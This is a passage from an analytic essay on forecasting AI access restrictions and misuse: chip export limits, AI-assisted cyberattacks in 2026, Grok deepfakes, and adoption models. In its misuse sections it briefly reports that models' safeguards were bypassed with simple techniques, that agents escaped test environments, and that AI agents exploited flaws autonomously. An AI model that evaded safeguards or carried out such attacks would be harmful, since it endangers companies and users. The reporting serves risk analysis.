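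A longer and more complete pause would be a better test, but its effect would still be hard to detect. For example, a developer's models might gain 4 points on a capability index every three months, with the score rising with the logarithm of effective compute. After a six-month pause with full catch-up, its next model would score 8 points more than the last. If the pause had halved algorithmic progress, the gain would be 6.4 points. One release can easily differ from its trend by 1.6 points for unrelated reasons, so a forecaster would need several models from before and after the pause, all tested in the same way.

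### When the chips themselves are missing

A developer that has paused training usually still has its chips, but a firm that couldn't buy any may be far behind its rivals when the limit ends. If two firms start with equal compute and a limit holds one to doubling its compute each year while the other's grows fivefold, after two years the first has 4 times its original compute and the second has 25 times. If the limit then ends and the first firm's compute grows tenfold a year while its rival's still grows fivefold, the first would need more than two and a half years to catch up. It would also need sellers willing to supply it and a government willing to allow the imports.

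China's access to Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip, shows how much can happen between permission to sell a chip and its use. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that export licenses would be denied with case-by-case review.

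The rule left many conditions in place, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers bought for domestic use. A third party in the United States had to test the chips, and those that entered the country on their way to China then faced a 25% tariff. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

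Six months later, hardly any chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His remark covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

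Slow American licensing may be part of the reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, which suggests that approvals were slow and that he wanted the sales to go ahead.

China limited H200 imports more tightly than the United States limited exports. Chinese officials also decide case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries under Chinese licences on 21 August, seven months after the American rule. The United States reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved buyers had the same allowance, the United States had permitted up to a million chips. China was considering allowing fewer than 200,000, according to a July report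 that CNA cites in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

CNA reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. If "several" means five, these companies had received one chip for every twelve in storage. A cluster of 10,000 is also small by current standards. OpenAI used more than ten times as many processors to train Astra.

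Beijing doesn't want to depend more on American technology, and it wants companies to run their models on Chinese processors where they can. James says the deliveries are already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips have taken over the market. But prices suggest that companies still want the H200, so the low imports are a poor measure of demand. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. CNA also notes that Chinese alternatives can't yet match some of the H200's capabilities.

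Some of that demand has gone elsewhere. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Small quantities of H200s also reached China through intermediaries.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that these shipments had ended but didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the US government had moved to limit chip sales to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. This could close off another way for Chinese companies to get the same computing power. Nobody has confirmed that the US move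 is linked to Nvidia's decision.

The sales figure looks too low for the stockpile. If all $2.4 billion came from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each chip would have sold for $4,000, about a third of the list price of the weaker RTX card. So most of the stockpile must be missing from those sales. Nvidia may have recorded it in another period or under another country, or the Chinese buyers may not have paid yet. The estimate of 600,000 could also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people.

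Lifting a limit on chips allows companies to use more of them but doesn't ensure that they will. The number of chips that Chinese companies can use in the mainland through official channels is at most the smallest of four quantities: what the US government licenses, what Nvidia ships, what the Chinese government admits, and what the companies want and can install. Raising one therefore has no effect if another is lower. In August the smallest was the number the Chinese government admitted. Since November, for new shipments, it has been the number Nvidia ships.

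A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply them. Given a 50% chance that Nvidia resumes shipments within six months, and a 30% chance that Beijing would then approve large imports, the chance of large new deliveries is 15%. The chips already in Hong Kong need a separate forecast because they may require only Beijing's approval.

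## Measure misuse separately from use

A forecaster can learn little about harm from counts of users, downloads or chips. Someone with access to a capable model causes harm only if they have the intent and the ability, find a target and get past its defences. Each of these conditions can change while the number of users stays the same.

### From access to harm

For break-ins at companies, the chain is

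successful attacks per month = users × share who intend harm × share of those who are able × attempts each × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model has a million users, and one in 10,000 wants to break into companies. Of those 100 people, 10 are able to. Each tries 20 companies a month and 5% of attempts succeed, which makes 10 successful attacks a month. If another million people join and none has criminal intent, there are still 10 a month. But if the model improves so that 40 of the 100 are able to attack, and each can try 100 companies a month, there are 200 successful attacks a month with no new users. If companies then repair enough flaws to halve the success rate, the number falls to 100.

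AI has already enabled some people to carry out cyberattacks that they couldn't have before. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models supplied much of the skill he lacked, but he was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from. Researchers know about him because of his carelessness, so known cases probably lean towards careless attackers like him.

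Each attacker is also making more attempts. In Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Google's security firm Mandiant, says a team of a few people can now target hundreds of organisations.

A model that does one step of an attack well may still leave the attacker to do the others. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser, but Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Tests of exploit-building therefore measure only part of what an attacker needs.

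### What the indicators count

Every common indicator of misuse can rise without more harm, and every one of them misses some harm.

| Indicator | Why it can rise without more harm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that security firms handle | Publicity makes companies check their systems, and victims call several firms | Breaches nobody notices, and victims whom busy firms turn away |
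| Flaws that attackers exploit | Detection improves, or one campaign uses several flaws in a month | How many victims each flaw had |
| Flaws that researchers disclose | Defenders search harder | Flaws that cloud companies fix without announcing them |
| Posts on criminal forums | Curiosity, fashion and advertising | Groups that talk in private |
| Accounts that developers ban | Detection improves or the rules tighten | Use of open weights, and use through stolen accounts |

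The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* reports that discussion of AI grew by 45% and discussion of bypassing models' safety rules by roughly three quarters. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and of phishing by 8.5%. The fall in ransomware mentions does not show that ransomware attacks halved. Police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the drop, and some forum members may just have moved on to other topics.

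Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek climbed sharply on the same forums. Criminals have an obvious reason to prefer models that no provider monitors, but a post about a model isn't evidence that the poster has used it successfully, or at all.

Registration counts are hardly better as a measure of misuse. Researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined leaked source code from a service that sold "unrestricted" AI to hackers. It had more than 4,000 registered users, but only about 200 had paid, Kommersant reports, so counting every registration as a criminal user would have overstated the number of paying customers about twentyfold. Those customers got an ordinary open-weight model from the French developer Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. It retold public articles about security, and the advertised attack features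 didn't exist.

The same researchers collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. In five, a model acted autonomously or nearly so. Some of those five were legal searches for flaws or tests in which agents escaped from their environment, so fewer than five were autonomous attacks by criminals.

Counts of banned accounts depend heavily on what a developer can recognise. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged the lone hacker's requests once and Opus 4.5 flagged them nine times. The same man was behind both figures, though he may have used Opus more. Someone comparing the two developers' records would think OpenAI had far less of a problem. Uren concludes that a developer can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing what the user intends.

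Stolen keys make the count less accurate. A key is the code that identifies a paying customer's software to the developer, and one forum seller offers a tool that runs on other people's keys. If the developer responds with a ban, it bans the victim, who also gets the bill. Such fraud has produced charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026).

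A forecaster who sees misuse fall after a wave of bans should wait for at least six months of data before calling the decline lasting. Uren lists three criminal services that came back after police shut them down: SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee within about five and DanaBot within six. Another service, Rhadamanthys, initially gained customers from those the police had closed. These are ordinary malware businesses, but people who misuse AI have the same reasons to return or switch, as in the SIS model.

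### Google's counts of exploited flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. An n-day is a flaw they exploit after it becomes public, on systems their owners haven't updated. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counts both.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026. August alone had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average is 9 or 10 a month, not far above the 8.3 a month in 2023, when Google counted 100 in the year. The annual total then fell to 78 in 2024 and rose to 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

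August therefore accounts for about half of the year's rise over 2025. Zero-days do not turn up independently of one another. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's own warning that vendors' disclosure schedules and spikes in attackers' campaigns can sway the monthly counts. August's 22 is therefore weaker evidence of a change than it would be if zero-days turned up independently at nine or ten a month, in which case a month with 22 would occur less than once in a thousand months. A second month at that level would be much better evidence than August alone.

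The total number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to 18. Zero-days account for 3 of the extra 7.5, and n-days for the other 4.5. GTIG thinks attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes and announcements into working attacks more quickly. If so, speeding up updates will do more good than finding new flaws.

The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose faster than any of these totals, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Google's ratings differ from the industry's standard severity scores, but this count is harder to dismiss than the overall one because it leaves out minor flaws.

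Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, yet attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* gives a historical figure of 5% to 6%. The percentage would fall even if attackers were as active as before, because there are more disclosures and attackers had little time to exploit the flaws disclosed in August.

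Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of the announcement, and five more followed within seven days. Google treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

### From Mythos to Black October

From 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave vetted access to Mythos Preview to 11 founding partners in Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations. It offered them $100 million in usage credits. According to Just Security, at least one outside group gained access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

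Criminals were using AI to exploit unknown flaws within weeks, though there's no sign that they used Mythos. On 11 May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with AI, which the group had planned to use on a large scale. SiliconANGLE (2026) says the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with that plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company may have prevented the attack by discovering the plot. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code, including an invented severity score, so this method would miss criminals who tidy up their code.

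By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any offensive task in Irregular's tests.

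The security industry calls what followed "Black October". The best-known episode involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, security firms and researchers to prepare fixes before the announcement on 21 October. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, cites an Amazon report that attackers were using the exploit by 17 October, and one company released the fix more than six hours early. The Internet Archive went offline, as did many smaller sites, some by choice while they waited for the fix.

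On 29 October hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That theft adds only one to a count of incidents but could exceed all other losses that month, so forecasters who predict "more harm" should specify whether they mean incidents or losses. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency firms have lost money to hackers for many years, which makes them a weak test of whether AI has changed anything.

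### The Reuters survey

Reuters asked 16 firms what they had seen in October. The firms respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or sell related technology. Most reported large increases, and many put them between 30% and 100%. The Business Times published the results, including growth figures for the twelve firms below, in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

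| Firm | October 2026 compared with a year earlier or another baseline |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls for response teams from regular customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks |
| Cisco | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Each up by about two thirds |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level |
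| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

The median rise is about two thirds, but the firms counted different things. Calls for help exaggerate a surge when firms are full. If firms go from accepting every call to refusing half of them, and victims keep trying, the average victim makes two calls instead of one, and the number of calls doubles without any new victims. Incident counts understate a surge, because a firm with no free staff can't take on more cases. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

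Comparisons with October 2025 also include everything that changed in the eleven months before October 2026. Steady growth of 2.9% a month would produce Rapid7's 41% rise without any surge in October, and the firm describes "a year-long climb in volume". Cisco's comparison with its 2026 average is better evidence of a sudden increase. So is Carmakal's account that Mandiant had been extremely busy for twelve months but saw a sharp increase in the last two.

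Rapid7's figures also show why severe incidents should be counted separately. If 20 of every 100 incidents were severe in October 2025, then 20 of every 141 were severe a year later, and minor incidents had risen by 51%. Sophos had the same number of cases but spent 23% more billable hours on them, so the average case took more work. A shortage of responders can therefore come partly from harder cases or more thorough investigations.

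All of these firms sell protection and may gain from alarm, which makes the flat counts at Sophos and Huntress, and Rapid7's flat count of severe incidents, more credible. Still, ten of the twelve firms reported rises of more than 25%, and repeat calls and nervous customers are unlikely to explain all of that. Attacks probably did increase, but it is much less certain by how much, or whether serious attacks rose as fast as minor ones.

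Outages are an even worse measure of misuse. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that failures at Microsoft, at banks and in American air traffic control were more likely caused by companies and agencies rushing out updates to stay ahead of attackers than by the AI hackers many people blamed. Those failures are a consequence of AI-assisted hacking, but they aren't attacks.

### How much came from open weights?

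The timing fits the view that open weights caused the surge. GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August and the surge followed within about two months, roughly the time a criminal group might need to set up new tools. Google later found direct evidence of attackers using open-weight models. An exposed server held a system of AI agents for finding and exploiting flaws, connected to several locally run models. The weights of such models are almost certainly public, unless someone stole them. Google described this as the first attack it had observed in which AI found and exploited flaws without human help.

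But other changes also fit the timing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, had been on general sale since 9 July, and Calif, one of the teams that found the PHP flaws, used it. The security firm Wiz found both flaws independently. Dan Lorenc, whose company released the fix early, says his team found one of them in a night with a frontier model and a very simple request, though they already knew a serious PHP flaw was about to be announced. This shows that a skilled attacker wouldn't have needed open weights to find the flaws, but not which model, if any, the attackers used.

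Several increases also came too early for GLM-5.3 to have caused them. Its weights were released near the end of August, so it can't account for most of that month's 22 zero-days. The lone hacker's 14 break-ins and the criminal exploit in May came earlier still. So did a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with only a handful of successes. Older open-weight models could have contributed to some of the increase in 2026, but that would mean the release of GLM-5.3 was not the turning point.

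Press accounts can also confuse open weights with open-source agent software. The experts Reuters consulted blamed "freely available agentic tools", which are programs that direct a model through a long task. Many can work with either closed or open models. The FBI warned in November about one such framework, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026). CrowdStrike, a security firm, says a group allegedly working for Chinese intelligence used an AI tool meant to help website developers check their own sites. Better agent software can increase misuse of models that have been public for months, even if nobody releases another model.

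Open weights probably account for some of the October attacks, but the public evidence doesn't support calling them the main cause. Investigators could narrow the range of estimates by recording which model an attacker used whenever they recover the attacker's tools. If 60 of 100 such cases involved local models, that would be far stronger evidence than any comparison of release dates, though careless attackers would still be overrepresented. Investigators would also benefit from knowing how many of the attackers who used local models could have done the same with a closed one.

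### What the delay bought defenders

Anthropic justified Glasswing in April by warning that other developers would soon have similar models and that the fallout "could be severe". It wanted defenders to find flaws first, and it says they found more than 10,000 in critical software before comparable models arrived.

After a flaw is found, maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it, which Just Security says has typically taken weeks to months. PHP's fixes took about two months to prepare. Suppose a typical fix takes 60 days to write and another 30 to be installed on most systems. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Mythos Preview, so only flaws that defenders found in the first 53 days, by 30 May, would have been closed by then. If defenders found flaws at a steady rate, that is 37% of the flaws they found before the weights came out. If the weights had come out a month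 later, the flaws found in the month after 30 May would also have been closed.

On these assumptions, a restriction shorter than 90 days closes almost no security gaps. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, and it took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well. A delay helps only if defenders have the model while everyone else waits.

Defenders also have to close the flaws that attackers would have found. If software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, removing several thousand makes little difference. The PHP case suggests more overlap, since Calif, Wiz, Lorenc's team and the attackers all found flaws in the same place. But PHP is an obvious target, and stories about flaws that only one team found attract less attention. The case also shows a gap in the protection that Glasswing provided. PHP is among the most widely used software on the web, yet the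 flaws were still open in October, more than six months after partners got Mythos.

Lambert doubted that the delay had mattered much. Earlier in the autumn he wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk. His main evidence was how little had visibly happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release. On 30 October, after the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures, he still largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software.

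A quiet September is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. By September, defenders had spent five months with Mythos and had fixed some of the flaws that an attacker with the same ability would have found in the spring. A leak would also have given the model to every defender, including the schools, hospitals and small software projects that Glasswing left out. When attacks reached the Internet Archive in October, its staff wrote fixes with Claude and used local models to simulate attacks on their own systems. But to keep up, thousands of unprepared defenders would have had to start using a leaked model as quickly as a few determined attackers, which seems unlikely for organisations that take months to install a finished update.

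Lambert quotes two people who expected far worse from a leak. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" because attackers would have unknown flaws for nearly all software. October was milder than either predicted. Mowshowitz compares the PHP episode to the year 2000 computer problem, which could have gone badly if people hadn't done the work to prevent it. He may be right, but the comparison makes his view hard to test because a mild outcome can count as proof that the preparation worked. A better test would compare systems that owners updated before attacks began with similar systems they updated afterward.

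Uren thinks the debate over access to Mythos is moot because governments can't keep such models from criminals. He thinks governments should put less effort into export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

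There are good reasons to plan for a buffer of months. Leading American developers hide their models' full reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese customers, yet open-weight models have got closer to the frontier on hacking tests. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know it's worth attempting. Better agent software can also narrow the gap without another large training run. A few months is still useful, but a restriction mostly postpones the same harm unless it comes with a programme of repairs.

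The next buffer could be more useful if repairs get faster. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling these flaws, which is based on the company's experience with PHP and lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. In the example above, cutting the 90 days to 45 would have raised the share of finds closed in time from 37% to 69%, a larger gain than another month of restriction would have brought.

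### Sexual images follow access more closely

Making sexual deepfakes requires much less of a person. An image generator does the skilled work, there are no software defenses to get past, and the image is harmful as soon as it exists. Misuse can therefore rise within days of a feature's release and fall just as quickly when the developer removes it.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days of the same period. Different definitions explain much of the gap, and neither figure measures how many images were made without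 consent.

X limited Grok's image features on the platform to paying subscribers on 9 January and the following week announced further limits on editing pictures of real people. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. As with Fable 5, the product had changed by the time access returned, so a fall in images afterwards wouldn't show what the blocks had achieved.

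Counting the images made after the limits is also hard. The January estimates cover what Grok posted publicly on X, but users could still make images in its separate app, where outsiders can't count them. Reuters' reporters tested Grok in mid-January and got sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests, even though in many cases they had told it that the person hadn't consented. That is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it doesn't measure how many people were still misusing the tool. A national block stops people in Malaysia from making images, but people elsewhere can still make images of Malaysians.

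Downloadable models offer a way round all of these restrictions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 public model variants made to depict particular people, 96% of which targeted women. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each, but a download may lead to thousands of images or to none. Someone determined to make such images could have used one of these models throughout the Grok blocks. Grok let millions of people who would never have installed a model make the images by posting a public reply, and a forecast for the day a block ends should start with those people.

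## Choose between models and check the forecast

A waiting-list model can forecast a reopening but can't predict when an equally capable open-weight AI system will appear. For each of six situations, the table lists a model to use, the data it needs and a sign that the model is failing.

| Situation | Model | Data it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short suspension of a hosted service | Trend from before the suspension, plus the share of former users who return | Several full weeks of earlier use, and the same accounts followed across the suspension | Most users after the return are new, or rivals' use moves as much on the same dates |
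| Long period of vetted access | Bass model with a waiting list | Weekly sign-ups, cancellations and first-time users | The first-week jump is far smaller than the waiting list |
| National block | Comparison with similar countries, corrected for leakage | The same measure of use in each country before, during and after the block | The countries' trends had diverged before the block |
| Open-weight release | Two-clock rule for availability, and earlier releases at the same age for use | Scores on a stated test, and downloads of models of similar size | The new model equals the closed one only on short tasks, or downloads rise while paid use doesn't |
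| Repeated misuse under account bans | SIS model with independent entrants | The number of people able to misuse the model, and the rates at which they start, stop and return | Misuse settles far from the level that the measured rates imply |
| Training pause | Growth of effective compute, with full and partial catch-up | What the pause stopped, and several models from before and after it, tested in the same way | Releases slip for reasons unrelated to compute, such as safety reviews |

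Forecasting one episode may require several of these models. After a period of vetted access, for example, a forecaster would use the waiting-list model for adoption and the two-clock rule for availability, and would forecast misuse separately.

The Bass model assumes that nobody stops using a product, so its curve can't fall. Forecasting current users therefore requires a different version. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including one in which users stop at a constant rate μ. This version has the same form as the SIS model with independent entrants. With p at 0.02, q at 0.3 and μ at 0.1 a week, use levels off at 70% of the market instead of 100%. It still never peaks and then declines, because the rates are constant. A decline needs another cause, usually a newer product. The survey also covers a 1987 model by Norton and Bass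 in which people move from one generation of a product to the next. If 60% of the market has adopted an AI model and 30% of those adopters have moved to its successor, 42% of the market still uses the original.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) describes this rise and fall by how long a model takes to reach peak use after release and how long its use stays at or above half of that peak. Both measures are relative to the model's own peak, so a forecaster can compare a niche model with a popular one.

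### Comparisons on AI data

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, studied a document-analysis tool that a Fortune 500 company gave to 1,200 office workers. Their model of weekly active users has two components, curiosity that fades and practical use that grows:

A(t) = N × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

N is the initial use out of curiosity and U is the long-run level of practical use. This model scored 156.2 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, compared with 168.7 for a logistic curve with a temporary bump, 198.9 for a plain logistic curve, and 201.3 for the Bass model.

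This is weak evidence. It comes from a single firm, and outsiders can't check the company results because the published code covers only artificial data. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes 18 months of weekly data, which would be 78 observations, but its table gives 40. With 40 observations and the reported errors, the formula in the paper's code would put the two-component model's score about 118 points ahead of Bass, but the reported gap is 45. The fitted values imply that use was lowest around week 5, but the paper gives week 18.3.

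Bass and logistic curves were also bound to fit worse, because use at the company dipped and then recovered, and neither curve can fall. The recovery may instead have come from changes to the tool, which went from a separate chat window to a feature inside other software, and later to an agent. The comparison tests how well each curve fits past data, which is easier than forecasting. The two-component curve is still worth trying when a model returns amid heavy publicity and some of the first users are only curious.

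Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*. They chose 12 language models that had appeared on Hugging Face's trending list between July 2023 and June 2025, and found 24 periods in which one of these models stayed on the list for at least ten consecutive days. They gave each forecasting method the data from the first five days of a period and used it to forecast the number of new likes on each of the next five days.

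| Method | Average error (log scale) | Typical error as a factor | Error in the peak (likes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's new generative method | 0.38 | 1.5 | 55 |
| Combination of earlier products' curves | 0.45 | 1.6 | 70 |
| Quantile regression forest (machine learning) | 0.49 | 1.6 | 78 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 0.52 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Bass | 0.58 | 1.8 | 95 |

A forecaster can get most of the improvement over Bass with the fairly simple idea of borrowing the curves of similar products. The method that combines earlier curves closed about two thirds of the gap between Bass and the best method. In the same paper's test on sales of 86 Intel processors, it closed more than four fifths of the gap for forecasts up to eight weeks ahead.

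A like doesn't show that anyone used the model. The sample contains only models that were already popular, and accurate forecasts over five days are little evidence that forecasts over six months would be accurate. Zhou and colleagues also left out the simplest baseline, a forecast that the next five days will look like the last five.

Their method predicts fewer likes, with more uncertainty, for models whose users must accept terms before downloading. The data can't separate the effect of the terms from that of the publisher, because all five such models in the sample came from Meta or Google and none of the other seven did.

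### A market that never settles

Roman and Bertolotti extend their model of linked technologies to include investment, and in this version demand may never reach a stable level. For each technology they track supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and market size (u):

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

du/dt = σ × (demand for related technologies − own demand), or zero if that is negative

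Investment creates supply, which satisfies demand, and the resulting sales attract more investment. The parameter α measures how strongly investment responds to sales. If the response is too strong, supply keeps growing after demand has dropped, investment dries up, and the cycle restarts once demand recovers. For a single product with a fixed market, and with the paper's values for the other parameters, supply and investment die out if α is below 0.001, the market settles if α is between 0.001 and 0.005, and it cycles indefinitely if α is above 0.005.

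Instability is more likely when ten technologies are linked so that demand for one enlarges the markets of others. With α at 0.001, the linked market settles if σ is 0.001, but if σ is 0.005 it goes through irregular booms and busts, which generally get larger until demand collapses to zero. Two simulations whose initial demand differs by 0.01 diverge, so forecasters with imperfect data could not predict when a particular bust would happen.

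Roman and Bertolotti chose the values for illustration and compared the model with real data only qualitatively, using trading in NFTs (digital collectibles). Their equations also assume that supplying a product reduces demand for it. That may fit chip purchases better than use of a hosted model, since a subscriber who gets one answer often has another question. The model is most useful as a warning about forecasts that use will stabilise. If the swings in weekly use are getting larger, a few quiet weeks are poor evidence of stability.

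### Why early data don't fix the final size

For the number of adopters S, the Bass equation becomes

dS/dt = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

When S is small, the last term is negligible, so early data show the initial flow of adopters, pm, and the growth rate, q − p. They contain little information about m itself, because m has an effect separate from pm only through the last term.

Suppose one market has a million potential adopters, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.3 a week. Another has two million, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.29. Both start with 20,000 new adopters a week and a growth rate of 0.28. After four weeks they have 140,000 and 144,000 adopters, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. After twelve weeks they have 740,000 and 1,085,000.

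With early data, the usual fitting method also tends to underestimate m (the market size) and p, and to overestimate q. *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that under realistic marketing conditions, these errors can be 20% for m and p and 30% for q. The estimate of m is often close to the latest number of adopters, which makes a product look nearly saturated when it isn't. Across twelve real innovations, a 10% increase in observed adoption typically raised the estimate of m by 5% and lowered that of q by 10%. In a separate analysis of six innovations, adding parameters for flexibility made the estimates drift more.

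Forecasters can't correct this by adding a fixed percentage. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on the skew of the adoption curve. It is safer to run the forecast with several values of m, including one at least 25% above the estimate, because the true size is 25% above an estimate that is 20% too low.

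Extrapolating from early downloads can produce large errors, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Bhandari and colleagues' curve fitted the first 20 days closely, but it predicted 1.3 billion downloads by day 75. In September 2025, almost eight months after R1's release, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the total at 10.9 million, so the prediction was about 120 times too high. For fine-tuned versions, their formula failed altogether on at least ten of the 50 most popular base models.

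### A complete forecast

In this invented example, a developer announces a model on 1 March 2027 and gives 500 vetted organisations access to it. Everyone else will get access on 1 September. A forecaster writes down four predictions on the day of the announcement.

The forecast of use relies on rates from the developer's previous launch. About 100,000 organisations might buy the model. Each week, 1% of those still undecided join the waiting list, and 5% of those on the list give up for good. The vetted organisations are too few to make much difference to these rates. After 26 weeks, the share of the market still waiting is

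0.01 × (e^(−0.01 × 26) − e^(−0.05 × 26)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.125

If all of these organisations start in the first week, the model will have about 13,000 users, including the vetted ones. From then on, users recommend the model and 2% of them stop each week. Another 10.4% of the market gave up while waiting and will not return, so the share using the model, U, follows

dU/dt = (0.01 + 0.05U)(0.896 − U) − 0.02U

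This gives 37,000 organisations on 1 March 2028, 26 weeks after the lifting.

A pessimistic case has 80,000 potential buyers, no recommendations and 3% of users leaving each week. It gives about 10,000 organisations in the first week and 15,000 after 26 weeks. An optimistic case has 125,000 potential buyers, recommendations twice as strong and 1% of users leaving each week, which gives 16,000 and 77,000. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the model could be wrong in other ways, so the forecaster uses 10,000 to 16,000 as the 80% range for the first week and 15,000 to 77,000 as the 80% range after 26 weeks.

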